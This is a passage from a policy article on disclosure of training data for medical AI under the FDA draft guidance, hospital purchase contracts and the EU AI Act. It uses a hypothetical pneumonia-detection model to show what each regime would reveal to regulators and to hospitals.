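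A list of inputs can also fail to reveal discrimination, as it would have for the cost algorithm, which did not use race. Bonta's letter gives another example. The University of California San Francisco used a model to predict missed appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots, and poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. The general ban on discrimination can apply here, but someone first has to notice the pattern, which requires results by group as well as a list of inputs.

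#### FDA review

The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that looks for pneumonia on an X-ray. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the agency asks for much more information about data than HTI-1 required, including the source of the labels. The draft also includes an example model card that companies could adapt to tell users about a device's intended use, performance and limits.

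The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and even final FDA guidance consists mainly of recommendations. The draft encourages model cards but does not require them. The detailed description of the data goes to the FDA, and the public sees only a summary.

Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the tools HTI-1 covered are not devices under FDA review. For example, a score that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month may never go to the FDA. The FDA was always the more important source of scrutiny for imaging AI, but moving responsibility to it may mean that no regulator asks about the data behind scores built into a record system.

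#### Hospital contracts

A hospital can still demand documentation as a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the contract and requiring a new version with every model update. Health record companies have already written these entries for their current tools, so they would find it hard to argue that supplying them is a great burden. Hospitals can also save copies of the current entries before 28 December.

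A contract need not repeat the gaps in HTI-1. For the Northfield model, Eastbrook could also ask for:

- the source of the training labels and of the test labels
- the number of patients in each part of the split, and the number in more than one part
- the number of patients with and without pneumonia at each hospital
- notice of any known error in the data or labels, including errors found after the sale

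Unlike the old rule, a contract lets a hospital specify a remedy if an answer proves false. But small hospitals may have to accept the seller's standard terms, so they will be the least likely to receive the documents, and they are also the least able to test a model themselves.

Hospitals will also have to do more of their own monitoring. Nonalgorithmic cites Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This isn't necessarily an error rate, because such a system may deliberately pass doubtful cases to people. But anyone assessing the system would want this figure, and no description of its training data could have provided it.

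### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union requires more detailed documentation, but mainly for a different reader. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. This would normally include a pneumonia model.

Article 10 of the Act goes beyond disclosure and sets standards for the data. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider the setting in which people will use the system, and examine the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The article also covers how data are collected, where they come from and how they are prepared, including annotation and labelling. HTI-1 had no comparable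 standard, so a company that accurately described poor data could still comply.

Under Article 11, a developer must prepare technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including "datasheets" that describe the training data, their provenance, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how they were labelled. The documentation is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that assess products such as medical devices before sale.

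Hospitals receive the instructions for use, which Article 13 covers. The table compares the two.

| Information | Technical documentation for authorities | Instructions for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and known risks | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes, with dated and signed test reports | Yes, including the measures used |
| Performance for particular groups | Yes | When appropriate |
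| Origin and selection of training data | Yes | Relevant information, when appropriate |
| Labelling procedures | Yes | No specific requirement |
| Main characteristics of test data | Yes | Relevant information, when appropriate |

A notified body assessing the Northfield model would therefore learn that software had extracted the training labels from reports, but Eastbrook might not. The Act does not give hospitals a general right to see the technical documentation, and what the instructions must include "when appropriate" is open to dispute. A hospital that wanted the datasheet would have to ask for it in the contract.

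When necessary, the authorities can obtain access to the training, validation and test data, which almost no hospital can do. They could compare patient codes across the three sets, or have a radiologist reread a sample of X-rays, instead of accepting the developer's description. If they use this power regularly, developers will have a good reason to write accurate documentation. But a false answer could persist as easily as one did in the UCI heart disease files if the authorities mostly check that each heading has some text under it.

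It is too early to tell which of these will happen. Under the original Act, these duties would begin to apply to AI in medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, to allow more time for technical standards. On either timetable, a European hospital choosing a pneumonia model in December 2026 cannot yet rely on these duties and has to negotiate for information about the data, much as an American one does.
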